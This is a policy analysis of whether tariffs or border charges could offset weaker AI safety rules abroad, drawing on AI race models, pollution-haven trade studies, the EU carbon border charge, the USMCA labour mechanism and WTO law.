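Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race among three AI laboratories. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. A laboratory that goes faster is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it also increases the risk of a catastrophe that would affect all three. Each laboratory also has a business, which it keeps if it loses the race and no catastrophe happens.

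A laboratory in this model accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. The required reduction is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future earnings. κ (kappa) measures how much arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total potential gain. With Gan's numbers, the required reduction is about 8.3 percent a month. If a common rule set one speed for all three laboratories, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent, because none would fall behind the others.

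A duty that took the same share of the prize and of the existing businesses would leave π unchanged, so the laboratories would work just as fast. A duty that took 1 percent of the prize alone would lower the required reduction from 8.25 to 8.22 percent a month.

A much larger cut in the prize, of two-thirds, would lower π from 0.5 to 0.25. This has the same effect on the formula as halving κ, a case for which Gan gives results. The laboratories would reduce the share of their computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 8 percent, the race would take 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent.

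An importing country that accounts for 30 percent of the winner's sales could not take two-thirds of the prize, because the winner would lose less by leaving that market. Gan's figures also describe a scenario rather than a forecast. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the laboratories would put half their computing power into research.

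Gan's model also suggests that developers would undo part of the benefit of a safety requirement. In the basic version, each developer devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety. When Gan required all of them to devote 25 percent, they shifted computing power from customers to research, raising research's share from 50 to 75 percent, the most the rule allowed. The chance of a catastrophe still fell, but only to 54 percent. Gan assumes that developers earn nothing from customers during the race, which makes this shift look easier than it would be.

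### Fewer developers, or developers with less money

A duty that made foreign sales unprofitable might lead a developer to stop building frontier models. That would probably affect safety more than a small change in its budget. In Gan's calculations, three laboratories put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75 percent. With two laboratories, those figures fall to 11 percent and 53 percent. But a developer with a large home market or government support could lose its exports and continue building frontier models.

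*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors make a race riskier. In the paper's model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and adding firms shifts more of the industry's total towards speed.

The effect of taking resources away from every firm is less clear. More resources always make firms develop AI sooner, but whether that AI is more or less dangerous depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can make AI safer because firms spend some of them on safety, according to UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita's university department. Dziuda said the answer "isn't always to tax or restrict resources". If only a handful of developers can build frontier models, a duty that reduced their income might make those models more dangerous.

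In this model, once enough firms are racing, they continue even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it might as well try to win. A small duty is unlikely to persuade such a firm to stop.

### Minimum standards and subsidies

The models above cover catastrophes that threaten every developer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice. In Tsoy's model, one company provides an AI system to several competing businesses, and both the provider and the businesses can pay for extra safety training. The provider invests because businesses will pay higher fees for a safer system, but it must bargain over those fees and gets only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little.

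A minimum standard has more predictable effects here than a duty does in the other models. It changes nothing if it is no higher than the level of safety companies would choose anyway, and makes them invest more if it is higher. When an audit forces the provider to do more, the businesses may do less safety training of their own, but total safety does not fall.

As in the Anthropic example, a standard that is too strict can drive the provider out of the market. It can also lead businesses to stop using the model. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which is optimistic for any rule on foreign developers.

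Subsidies avoid the problem of exit, but the government has to pay for them, and who should receive them depends on whether the businesses already do some safety training. If they do, subsidizing them raises total safety. If they do none, the subsidy has to go to the provider.

A duty would weaken the provider's incentive to invest in safety. If it took 1 percent of the extra fees that a safer model earns, the provider would respond roughly as if safety training had become 1 percent more expensive, and would do slightly less of it. Businesses that do their own safety training would make up the difference, as long as the duty did not reduce their use of the model.

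### Where computing power for safety comes from

Developers have limited computing power, so using more of it for safety leaves less for serving customers or researching stronger models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asked which of those two uses developers should cut if a regulator wants to reduce danger with as little loss of service to customers as possible.

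Taking computing power from customers reduces their service now, while taking it from capability research delays the finished system and the computing power that customers could use once the research ends. In Gan's basic case, taking it from customers sacrifices less if they would get more than 63.5 percent of all computing power after the research ends. Below that share, customers lose little from a delay, so taking it from capability research sacrifices less.

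The answer also depends on the share of computing power that initially goes to research. If that share is above about 64 percent, capability research is the cheaper source whatever happens afterwards. Gan calculates that at least 73 percent of one frontier developer's spending on computing in 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. The estimates from Tom's Hardware put Anthropic's share in the first half of the year at about 66 percent, just above the threshold.

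A tariff would not steer computing power towards safety. It makes serving customers in one country less profitable but does not change the return on research. A developer that lost customers because of the tariff could use the freed chips to serve customers elsewhere or to train its next model. It would use them for safety only if it had another reason to.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes several national markets with different rules, so they cannot represent the mismatch between a worldwide saving and a duty charged in one country. The tariff calculations above therefore treat the duty as a small cut in a single worldwide prize.

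*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that do not trade with each other. The follower starts six months behind the leader and at first gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. When the follower races, some rules that make the leader's development safer increase the risk for the world, because they slow the leader late in the race and let the follower catch up when both have very capable systems.

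This supports the fear that one country's restraint can backfire, but it gives little reason to expect a tariff to help. If a tariff reduced the follower's computing power for research by a tenth, its own research would slow by about 5 percent. That research provides less than a fifth of the follower's early progress, so its overall progress would at first slow by only about 1 percent.

The models also mostly assume a fixed number of developers. Jensen and colleagues do not let developers enter or leave the contest, and say this makes their model unreliable in extreme cases where a developer might prefer to produce nothing. A high tariff could create such a case. It could also discourage a new company from starting, or encourage a domestic one to enter because the tariff protects it.

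No one has tested these models against developers' actual spending. A test would require data on how each company divides its computing power between safety and performance, and how that division changed when its costs or revenues changed. Developers do not publish these figures, so the value of θ, which determines whether more expensive computing power makes AI safer or more dangerous, is still a guess.

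## What tariffs and border charges have done about weaker environmental and labour rules

Economists have much better records of what factories spend on pollution control than of what developers spend on AI safety. For many years the US Census Bureau asked manufacturers what pollution rules cost them, and economists have compared the answers with trade data to see whether production moved to countries with weaker rules. Governments have tried charging for weak rules at the border. In January 2026 the EU began applying a carbon charge to imported steel and some other goods. Since 2020 the United States has been able to withdraw low tariffs from individual Mexican factories that stop their workers from organising.

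### Whether pollution rules drove production abroad

The pollution haven hypothesis is the claim that strict rules drive dirty industries to countries with weaker ones. *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues, 1995) reviewed two decades of research and found little support for it. The measured effects were small, could have been due to chance, or depended on the statistical method.

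Complying with pollution rules was cheap for most industries. In 1991, American manufacturers spent an average of 0.62 percent of their sales on running pollution controls. Printers and publishers spent 0.15 percent, while makers of petroleum and coal products spent 1.8 percent.

Jaffe and colleagues describe three studies of how environmental rules affect trade. Joseph Kalt compared 78 industries between 1967 and 1977 and found no clear link between rising compliance costs and falling net exports (exports minus imports). A link appeared when he looked only at manufacturing, and it grew stronger when he left out chemicals, even though chemical plants had some of the highest compliance costs. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found that the amount of labour goods required explained what the United States imported from Mexico in 1987, but pollution costs did not. James Tobey compared 23 countries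 and found that the strictness of their environmental rules did not explain their net exports in any of five heavily polluting industries.

A US government survey found that several furniture makers had moved from California to Mexico after the state tightened its rules on paints and solvents. But such cases were too rare or too small to show up clearly in national trade figures.

Jaffe and colleagues suggest several reasons why researchers found little effect from differences in environmental rules. Compliance made up about 2 percent of production costs by the Environmental Protection Agency's broader estimate, so differences in wages, energy and raw materials mattered more. Other rich countries had rules nearly as strict. Multinational companies were reluctant to build outdated plants abroad, especially after the deadly gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. Local companies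 in poorer countries often installed more pollution control than their laws required. The data were also poor, so researchers may have missed a real effect.

The small cost share became the most common explanation, but Ederington, Levinson and Minier tested it in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005) and found no support. They followed 382 American industries from 1978 to 1992 to see whether an industry's net imports rose when its pollution costs did. Comparing each industry with its own past removes the influence of permanent differences between industries, such as access to ore.

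Across all industries and trading partners, they found almost no effect. They found larger effects when they separated poorer trading partners from richer ones, and industries that can move easily from those that cannot. They measured mobility by shipping costs, the cost of building a plant, and the advantage of being near similar companies. The cost of building a plant mattered most.

| What Ederington and colleagues measured | Rise in net imports when pollution costs rise by 10% |
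|---|---|
| All industries, all trading partners | 0.4% (could be chance) |
| All industries, trade with countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | about 2% |
| Industries that are hard to move | 0.4% |
| Industries of middling mobility | about 2% |
| Industries that are easy to move | 3.2% |

(At one point the article's text calls the effect on mobile industries a decrease in net imports, but its coefficients are positive, which means an increase.)

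Industries with high pollution costs seemed to react less to each increase than other industries did. They should have reacted more if the small cost share explained the weak results. Most of the difference disappeared once Ederington and colleagues accounted for how easily industries can move. The dirtiest industries tend to be hard to move. For example, cement is expensive to ship, and a pulp mill is expensive to build.

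### Why later estimates were larger

Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, studied US trade with Mexico and Canada in about 130 groups of manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. They argue that earlier studies missed the pollution haven effect.

Comparing different industries at a single time can be misleading. In Levinson and Taylor's study of US trade with Canada and Mexico, the industries with the lowest pollution costs had higher net imports from Mexico than those with the highest costs, which could suggest that strict rules kept imports out. Levinson and Taylor think Mexico probably had an advantage in goods that took a lot of labour to make and happened to be fairly clean. Over time, however, net imports from both countries grew most in the industries whose pollution costs had risen most.

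The other reason is that trade can change the cost figures. For example, a new rule might close the dirtiest tenth of an industry's factories, and foreign factories might take over their sales. Imports would rise, but the remaining factories would be cleaner, so the industry's average spending on pollution control may fall. In the data, imports would then appear to have risen because regulation became cheaper.

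To avoid this problem, Levinson and Taylor predicted each industry's pollution costs from the incomes of the states where it operated and the pollution that other industries produced there, neither of which should have directly affected its trade. With this method, a 1 percent rise in pollution costs raised net imports by 0.4 percent from Mexico and 0.6 percent from Canada. When they only followed the industries over time, the estimates were 0.2 and 0.4 percent.

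The next table shows what the larger estimates imply for yearly trade, in 1982 dollars.

| | Mexico | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Average industry: rise in net imports due to pollution costs | $14 million | $79 million |
| Average industry: growth in imports plus exports | $154 million | $601 million |
| 20 industries with the largest cost increases: rise in net imports due to pollution costs | $82 million | $453 million |
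| The same 20 industries: growth in imports plus exports | $143 million | $595 million |

The effect equals about a tenth of the growth in trade for the average industry, and more than half for the 20 industries whose costs rose most. Levinson and Taylor warn that an average effect may be inaccurate for such extreme cases. Their method also failed a standard test of whether the conditions used to predict costs were unrelated to other influences on trade. But in every alternative version they tried, the estimates stayed positive and larger than those from only following the industries over time.

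Much of the disagreement among these studies comes from what each one averaged together. Grossman and Krueger compared industries in a single year, so differences in wages and natural resources could hide the effect of pollution rules. Ederington and colleagues controlled for permanent differences between industries, but found little effect until they separated mobile industries from immobile ones. They found no significant effect on trade with the rich countries of the OECD as a whole, while Levinson and Taylor found a clear one on trade with Canada, an OECD member. Canada's closeness to American customers may explain the difference.

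All of these studies measured regulation by what companies reported spending on it, which may be too narrow a measure. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, a Census Bureau working paper, used records from tens of thousands of American plants. Counties that fail federal air-quality standards have stricter rules. Among polluting plants that stayed open, those in such counties were about 2.6 percent less productive. Even the petroleum industry reported spending less than 2.6 percent of its sales on running pollution controls, so the rules may have cost factories more than their compliance budgets showed.

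Jaffe and colleagues add that most studies could not detect the effects of delay and lawsuits. That is a serious gap when applying the results to AI, because a few weeks' delay can cost a large developer more than a year of compliance work does.

### How the EU calculates its carbon charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is the most developed attempt to charge importers for weaker environmental rules abroad. European steelmakers must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. They get some free, based on the emissions of the most efficient tenth of plants making the same product, according to SteelOrbis' *European Commission*, a summary of an official report from November 2026.

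The EU is withdrawing these free allowances as it phases in the border charge. According to S&P Global's *Europe's steel industry faces its 2026 reckoning with CBAM* (2026), the EU cuts them by 2.5 percent in 2026, 5 percent in 2027 and nearly half by 2030, and ends them in 2034.

Eurometal's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* gives the formula for the charge on a tonne of imported steel. With brackets added to make the order clear, it is:

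charge = (emissions − benchmark × CBAM factor) × carbon price − carbon price paid abroad

An importer goes through four steps:

1. It finds out how much carbon dioxide the foreign mill emitted to make the steel. If it has no verified figure, it must use a default value that the EU has set for that product and country.
2. It subtracts a credit that matches the free allowances European mills still receive. This is the benchmark for efficient production multiplied by the CBAM factor, which is 97.5 percent in 2026.
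3. It multiplies the remaining emissions by the carbon price. In 2026 this is the average price of European allowances in the quarter when the steel arrived, as the European Commission's *First CBAM certificate price is now available* (2026) explains. It was €75.36 a tonne in the first quarter and, according to SteelOrbis, €75.28 in the second.
4. It deducts any carbon price that it can prove the producer has already paid abroad.

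Suppose a mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the benchmark is 1.4 tonnes. In early 2026 the credit covers 1.365 tonnes, so the importer pays about €48 for the remaining 0.635 tonnes. If the mill had already paid €10 in carbon tax at home, the importer would pay about €38. The table shows what happens if the mill cuts its emissions to 1.5 tonnes and the carbon price stays the same.

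| Emissions per tonne of steel | Charge in 2026 | Charge in 2034, with no free allowances |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tonnes | €47.85 | €150.72 |
| 1.5 tonnes | €10.17 | €113.04 |
| Saving from the cut | €37.68 | €37.68 |

The credit makes the charge much smaller in the early years, but the mill still saves the same amount for each tonne of emissions it cuts, because the credit depends on the benchmark and not on the mill's own emissions. A government can therefore phase in such a charge without weakening the incentive to cut emissions, at least for mills that emit more than the credit covers.

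### The first year of the carbon charge

No importer has paid the EU's carbon border charge yet. From February 2027, importers can buy certificates for their 2026 imports, according to Flexport's *2026 CBAM Update* (2026). Mondaq reports that importers must hand over the certificates by 30 September 2027 or pay a penalty of €100 for each tonne of emissions not covered. Any effects in 2026 therefore came from costs that buyers and sellers expected.

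The EU's carbon border system started on time. The Brussels Times' *Tougher EU customs checks as carbon border rules enforce 50-tonne limits* reports that more than 12,000 businesses had applied for permission to import by 7 January and about 4,100 had received it. Iron and steel made up 98 percent of the 1.66 million tonnes declared in the first six days.

EU steel imports fell by 23 percent in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier. But they had risen by 53 percent in the previous quarter, probably in part because buyers stocked up before the charge began. These figures come from the European Steel Association, which represents EU steelmakers (Kadıoğlu, 2026, in *EUROFER*). The association put the fall for the first half of the year at only 5 percent.

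Changes in imports from individual countries did not match the size of the charge. The next table compares the charge on hot-rolled coil, a common steel product, with the change in all finished steel shipments to the EU. The charges for Vietnam, Turkey and India come from Fastmarkets' *European Commission publishes first CBAM certificate price*, and the charge for Indonesia comes from Flexport.

| Country | Charge per tonne using default values, early 2026 | Change in shipments from a year earlier |
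|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | €94 | −49% |
| Turkey | €101 | −13% |
| India | €254 | +12% |
| Indonesia | up to €580 | +19% |

Steel shipments to the EU grew from the two countries with the highest default carbon charges and fell from the two with the lowest. Buyers had signed many of the contracts in 2025, before they knew the final charges, and mills with verified emissions data pay much less than the default. The EU was also tightening its limits on steel imports at about the same time, which makes the effect of the carbon charge even harder to isolate.

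Measuring emissions for the EU's carbon border charge proved difficult, even though everyone agreed on the unit. S&P Global's *European steel sector reels from carbon border tax hit* (2026) reports that the European Commission published more than 1,600 pages of calculation factors in December 2025, a few weeks before they took effect. One trader complained that the default values for Taiwanese stainless steel seemed to come from other countries' data. The head of Eurometal, which represents steel distributors, said that emissions verifiers would not be accredited until July 2026. Distributors have an interest in weakening the charge, but the late publication is on record.

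The EU expects companies to look for ways around its carbon border charge. A charge on imported steel gives manufacturers a reason to build products such as washing machines abroad and import those instead. The European Commission has therefore proposed extending the charge to 180 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium, starting in 2028, according to SteelOrbis.

### Whether the charge changes conduct abroad

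Before the EU introduced its charge, economists used computer models to estimate how well such a charge would work. They measured carbon leakage, the rise in emissions abroad as a share of the cut at home. If Europe cuts 100 tonnes and foreign emissions rise by 14 tonnes as a result, leakage is 14 percent.

Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?*, combined 310 estimates from 25 studies. Average leakage was 14 percent without a border charge and 6 percent with one. When they held the models' other assumptions constant, the charge reduced leakage by 6 percentage points. Some leakage remains because Europe's lower demand for fuel makes it cheaper elsewhere, so other countries burn more, and a charge on steel cannot prevent this.

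These estimates suggest that a border charge can roughly halve a fairly small problem. They are model predictions, and the 2026 trade figures are too noisy to test them.

Some evidence suggests that foreign governments have responded to the EU's carbon border charge. S&P Global's *Inside CBAM's first year* (2026), a podcast summary, credits the charge with speeding up carbon pricing from India to Brazil. The summary doesn't measure the effect, but governments have a clear motive to price carbon themselves. If India charges its steelmakers €10 for carbon, the European importer deducts that €10 from what it owes the EU. India's government collects money that would otherwise go to Europe, and the steel costs the European buyer no more.

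There is less evidence about companies. In the first year they mostly had to obtain verified data, and traders looked for ways to protect themselves from changes in the carbon price, neither of which reduces emissions. A mill with two furnaces could also lower its charge without changing how it makes steel, by sending steel from the cleaner furnace to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere.

### A complaint against a single factory

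Labour rules offer a different model, in which the penalty falls on one workplace. The trade agreement among the United States, Mexico and Canada, which took effect in July 2020, includes the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, a procedure for complaints that a particular factory denies workers the right to form a union and bargain collectively.

If the United States believes that a Mexican factory is doing this, it can ask Mexico to investigate. Meanwhile, it can delay finalizing the customs duties on the factory's goods, which leaves the importer unsure what it will owe. The two governments then try to agree on a fix. If they fail, a panel can examine the case, and the United States may eventually charge higher duties on the factory's goods. It can block goods from repeat offenders altogether.

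The first case concerned a General Motors pickup truck plant in Silao. In April 2021, workers were voting on whether to keep a contract negotiated by a long-established union when Mexican officials halted the vote because of irregularities. The United States requested a review in May. The two governments agreed on a new vote with inspectors present, and in August the workers rejected the contract by 3,214 votes to 2,623. In February 2022 they elected an independent union by a large majority. A few months later it negotiated a wage increase of 8.5 percent.

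General Motors changed course without having to pay a penalty duty, but it had risked losing the agreement's low tariffs and facing the ordinary American duty of 25 percent on its trucks. As a rough illustration, if the plant exported 200,000 trucks a year at $25,000 each, that duty would come to $1.25 billion. If it employed 6,000 people at $10,000 a year, the wage increase would cost about $5 million. A duty designed to offset the saving from lower wages would have been about 0.1 percent.

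The procedure therefore worked as a penalty far larger than the company's saving. The threat from the United States was probably not the only reason for the change at Silao, because Mexico had reformed its labour law in 2019 and required votes on existing contracts.

The outcome was worse at VU Manufacturing, a car-parts plant in Piedras Negras. Workers there chose an independent union in 2022 after a first complaint. A second complaint followed in 2023, over accusations that the company had refused to bargain in good faith. The plant closed later that year, and its workers lost their jobs. The United States has used the procedure dozens of times, but these cases cover only plants that attracted a complaint, so they don't measure how far the threat of one changed conditions at the thousands of other factories that export from Mexico.

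### How far AI developers resemble factories

The cost of AI safety rules looks similar to that of ordinary pollution rules. American manufacturers spent about 0.15 to 1.8 percent of their sales on running pollution controls, and estimates of AI compliance costs range from 0.04 to 3 percent of total costs. The carbon charge on steel is much larger. Foreign sellers were offering European buyers steel at around €610 a tonne in early 2026, according to S&P Global. The €48 charge in the worked example is 8 percent of that price, and the €151 charge in 2034 would be 25 percent. A charge of that size can change where a buyer gets its steel, but that is weak evidence about the effect of a duty of less than 1 percent on AI.

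The trade studies give a rough idea of how much AI business a safety rule might shift abroad. By Levinson and Taylor's larger estimates, a rule that cost 0.5 percent of an industry's value added (its sales minus what it buys from other companies) would raise net imports by 0.07 percent of domestic sales if the rival country were like Mexico, and by 0.4 percent if it were like Canada. Both figures are small, but they assume that AI services behave like the average factory product. Ederington and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, because the size of the cost did not predict how strongly industries reacted.

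The EU's carbon border charge can reward foreign producers for cutting emissions, but a similar charge would not reward AI developers for safety testing in the same way. A steel mill pays to cut emissions on each tonne it makes, and the EU charges for each tonne it imports, so a mill that sells a tenth of its steel in Europe can clean up that tenth and avoid the charge on it. Safety testing is a fixed cost, so a developer cannot do a tenth of it for a tenth of its customers. A charge might still reward safeguards that a developer can run for one country's customers.

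But a fixed cost also has an advantage for the importing country. The mill can keep making dirty steel for everyone else. If a trade measure did persuade a developer to test a model for European customers, its other customers would benefit too, because they use the same model.

The comparison with carbon is weakest on measurement. Officials can calculate carbon dioxide emissions in tonnes from fuel records and meters, but the EU still needed 1,600 pages of factors and an unpopular set of default values. AI safety has no comparable unit, and two developers could spend the same amount on testing yet learn very different things about their models.

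Under the carbon charge, an importer without verified data has to use a default value that is often much higher than the real emissions, which gives the foreign mill a reason to open its records. A government could similarly assume that a developer has done no safety work until it provides evidence. The Mexican procedure is a closer match because officials check facts with yes-or-no answers, such as whether workers voted by secret ballot. They could check in the same way whether a developer published a safety framework or gave outside evaluators access before release. These checks would confirm that the work took place, but not that it was done well.

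A procedure aimed at named companies is more practical for frontier AI than for steel because there are few frontier developers. Thousands of businesses import steel into the EU, and officials set default values by country because they cannot inspect every mill in advance. Officials could investigate each frontier developer separately, as the United States did with General Motors. But the small number of developers also makes the trade statistics a poor guide, because a result that holds on average across 382 industries may be wrong for a market in which one company's decision can change the total.

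AI is also probably easier to move than cement or steel. Sending a model's answers across a border costs almost nothing, so shipping costs do not protect domestic developers. Data centres are expensive to build, but a developer can rent computing power in another country instead. Developers may stay where they are mainly because skilled researchers cluster in a few cities, but Ederington and colleagues found no clear evidence that such clustering made industries less sensitive to regulation. If AI behaves like the most mobile industries they studied, its trade would be eight times as sensitive to compliance costs as trade in the least mobile ones.

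Pollution rules usually apply where a factory operates, so a company can escape them by moving the factory and shipping its goods back. A developer cannot escape the EU's AI Act or New York's law by moving, because both apply to models used in their territory, wherever the developer is based. It might give up those markets rather than comply, like the owners of the plant in Piedras Negras, but its models would still be available everywhere else.

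## Whether a duty can be charged on AI services

Customs officers charge duty on steel at the port, where they can weigh it, read the invoice and ask for the mill's certificate. An AI service arrives as encrypted data, often thousands of times a day for one customer, and doesn't go through customs. To charge a cost-offsetting tariff, a government would need to know where the service came from, what it was worth and what its developer had spent on safety.

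### One sale in Munich

Suppose an insurance company in Munich uses a foreign model to summarise claims. It sends 500,000 requests a month at 2 cents each and pays the developer $10,000. A 1 percent duty on one request would be a fiftieth of a cent, so officials would have to charge it on the monthly bill, where it would come to $100.

The insurer could get the same summaries from the same model in other ways, and the duty would then raise a different amount.

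| How the insurer gets the model | What crosses the EU's border | Monthly yield of a 1% duty |
|---|---|---|
| It sends requests to a data centre in the developer's country | Requests and answers | $100 |
| It sends requests to the developer's servers in Frankfurt | One copy of the model, before the first sale | Nothing on the sale |
| It buys foreign claims software for $50,000 a month, of which $10,000 pays for the model | The software service | $100 or $500, depending on what counts as AI |
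| It downloads the model free and runs it on its own computers | One file with no price | Nothing |

When a foreign developer runs its model on servers in Frankfurt, the computation happens in Germany and a German subsidiary can make the sale. The only import is the copy of the model that the parent company sent. Customs officers could try to tax that copy, but the parent and its subsidiary set its price themselves. Officials normally check such a price against similar sales between unrelated companies, but developers rarely sell copies of their best models, so there are few comparable sales.

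Developers already have reasons to run models near their customers. Answers arrive faster, and some privacy laws restrict sending personal data abroad. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, describes such restrictions in the EU, India and China. A duty on answers generated abroad would add another reason. A developer could avoid an EU duty, for example, by renting servers in Frankfurt, without doing any more safety work.

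It is unclear how much of the claims software's price a duty should cover. A duty on the full price would also fall on ordinary programming, while a duty on the model's share would require the software company to disclose what it pays its supplier. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of possible AI taxes, illustrates the difficulty with the question of whether the electricity behind a search engine counts as AI-related if search results later help train a model. The EU faces a similar problem with washing machines that contain untaxed steel, but the steel stays the same after the machine leaves the factory, whereas a software company can switch to another developer's model overnight.

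A duty set as a percentage of the price collects nothing on a free model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is among those that have released models free to download. A government could instead charge a fixed sum per download, but one person can download the file and pass copies to everyone else. The developer also has no sales in the country for officials to seize or threaten.

### Which country an AI service comes from

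Customs rules usually assign a product to the country where it was last substantially changed. A developer might train a model in Texas, refine it in London, own it through a company in Singapore and run it in Frankfurt. If the developer started from a free model that another company had trained elsewhere, a fifth country would be involved. An official could defend any of these countries as the model's origin.

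None of them shows whether the developer does the safety work. A developer from a country with no rules may already follow EU or New York rules to sell there, but it would still pay a duty based on its home country.

Some governments have begun to write origin rules for digital products. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) describes an African trade agreement whose members promise duty-free treatment for digital products that originate in other member states, with the origin criteria in an annex. Companies benefit from proving their origin under that agreement, but a safety duty would give them a reason to hide it, perhaps by selling through a subsidiary in a country with strict rules.

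A government could avoid the problem by investigating named developers, as the United States does with Mexican factories. It would still have to measure their safety spending, which does not appear on any invoice. In subsidy investigations, officials send questionnaires to foreign companies and can use other available evidence when a company refuses to answer. Even if a developer reported its safety spending, officials would have to decide how much of an engineer's week was safety work that the law required. Anthropic, for example, says safety is part of the work of all its key teams, so its answer would be open to dispute.

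Collecting the money would be easier. Foreign companies that sell digital services to European consumers already charge value-added tax at the customer's national rate and pay it to a European tax office. Business customers usually report the tax themselves. The system works because the tax depends on the price and the customer's location, which the seller or buyer knows, and not on where the service came from or how its producer behaves.

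### The lapsed ban on electronic duties

In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), of which there are now 166, promised not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions". They had to renew this promise, known as the e-commerce moratorium, about every two years. Jose records that it lapsed temporarily after failed conferences in 1999 and 2003, although members were then disputing other matters.

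The moratorium lapsed again in March 2026, this time because members could not agree how long to extend it. USTR, the office that conducts American trade policy, blames Brazil and Turkey in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 members supported. According to Jose, the two countries wanted a two-year extension instead, and Turkey said in May that it would no longer block a temporary one. McLoone (2026) reports in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* that the General Council met on 5 and 6 October and made no decision on the moratorium.

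No rule for the whole WTO membership therefore specifically bans customs duties on electronic transmissions. Members never agreed on what a transmission was, so it is unclear how much the old promise restricted. Some developing countries thought it covered only the signal and not the film or software it carried, which would mean they could always have taxed the value of an AI service. Other members thought it covered everything sent electronically. The EU has long held that such transmissions can be services, to which customs duties do not apply.

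Jose explains that the promise was politically important but not enforceable through the WTO's dispute system. Even so, no member charged such a duty, probably because charging one was so difficult. Indonesia came closest in 2018, when it created a tariff category for downloaded software and similar products but set the rate at zero. It has since agreed with the United States to abolish the category.

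Many governments have renewed the promise among themselves. Sixty-seven members are bringing into force an Agreement on Electronic Commerce that permanently rules out these duties, including on content. A second group, of 23 members, made a similar promise that took effect on 8 May 2026. Both promises apply only between participants, so a participant could still impose duties on developers from outside its group.

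Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reports that opponents have blocked WTO recognition of the 67-member agreement. The United States criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to act as the agreement's official keeper, while the EU defended her. The American complaint concerned her authority, not the ban on duties.

The United States has been one of the moratorium's strongest supporters, and before the March conference it proposed making it permanent. Jose also cites an analysis of American tariff deals with nine trading partners, several of which promised never to charge duties on electronic transmissions. If the United States put a tariff on Chinese AI services, it would be using a power it has pressed other countries to give up.

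### Equal treatment and its exceptions

The end of the moratorium did not change the General Agreement on Trade in Services, the WTO's treaty on services. The treaty covers any government measure that affects trade in services, so a government cannot avoid it by calling a duty a tax. Under Article II, a member must treat services from all other members equally, apart from exemptions it has listed. A duty charged only on AI services from countries with weak safety rules would conflict with this requirement.

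Article XVII requires a member to treat foreign services no worse than its own, but only in sectors where it has made a commitment. The United States and the EU both made broad commitments on computer services in the 1990s. Nobody sold access to large language models then, and members have not settled how to classify such services. If they fall under the old commitments, a duty that only foreign developers pay would also conflict with Article XVII.

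A government might reply that tested and untested models are different services. But WTO judges look closely at whether services compete for the same customers, and the insurer in Munich would get much the same summaries from either model.

Article XIV allows exceptions for measures necessary to protect public order or human life and health. Preventing an AI-assisted biological attack would be a good reason to use it. But a 1 percent duty would be hard to defend as necessary to protect life, because a developer could pay it and keep selling an untested model. A requirement to test models before sale would fit the exception much better.

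The exception also forbids arbitrary discrimination and disguised protection of domestic companies. In a case that Antigua brought against the United States, the WTO's Appellate Body decided in 2005 that the United States could restrict online gambling to protect public morals. But the United States lost on one point because it had not shown that it applied the same restrictions to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. If a government charged foreign developers but overlooked poor testing by domestic ones, its case would have the same weakness.

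Aaronson argues that AI regulation can discriminate against foreign companies even when officials do not intend it to. She notes that American trade reports in 2023 and 2024 listed AI regulation as something that could distort trade.

### Why weak rules are not usually a subsidy

A government might instead call another country's weak rules a subsidy and charge a countervailing duty. Under Article 1 of the WTO's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures, a subsidy generally requires a "financial contribution by a government or any public body" that benefits the recipient. Grants and loans count, and so does money a government is owed but chooses not to collect.

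Weak rules benefit a developer by saving it the cost of complying, but its government has paid it nothing and given up no revenue. In 2001, a WTO panel in a case between Canada and the United States rejected the idea that every government measure that benefits producers is a financial contribution. The subsidy must also be specific to certain companies or industries, and a country with no AI safety law imposes no such requirements on any company.

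Under rules it adopted in 2024, the US Commerce Department can treat a foreign government's failure to collect a fine as a financial contribution. A country that passed a safety law and then ignored violations could therefore be easier to accuse of subsidising its developers than a country that never passed one.

Even if weak rules counted as a subsidy, a countervailing duty could not be charged on AI services, because such duties apply only to goods. WTO members have promised to negotiate about subsidies for services but have not agreed on countervailing duties for them. The WTO's subsidies agreement also limits a countervailing duty to the amount of the subsidy, which here would be what a developer saves under the weaker rules. A duty of that size is usually too small to make complying with stricter rules worthwhile.

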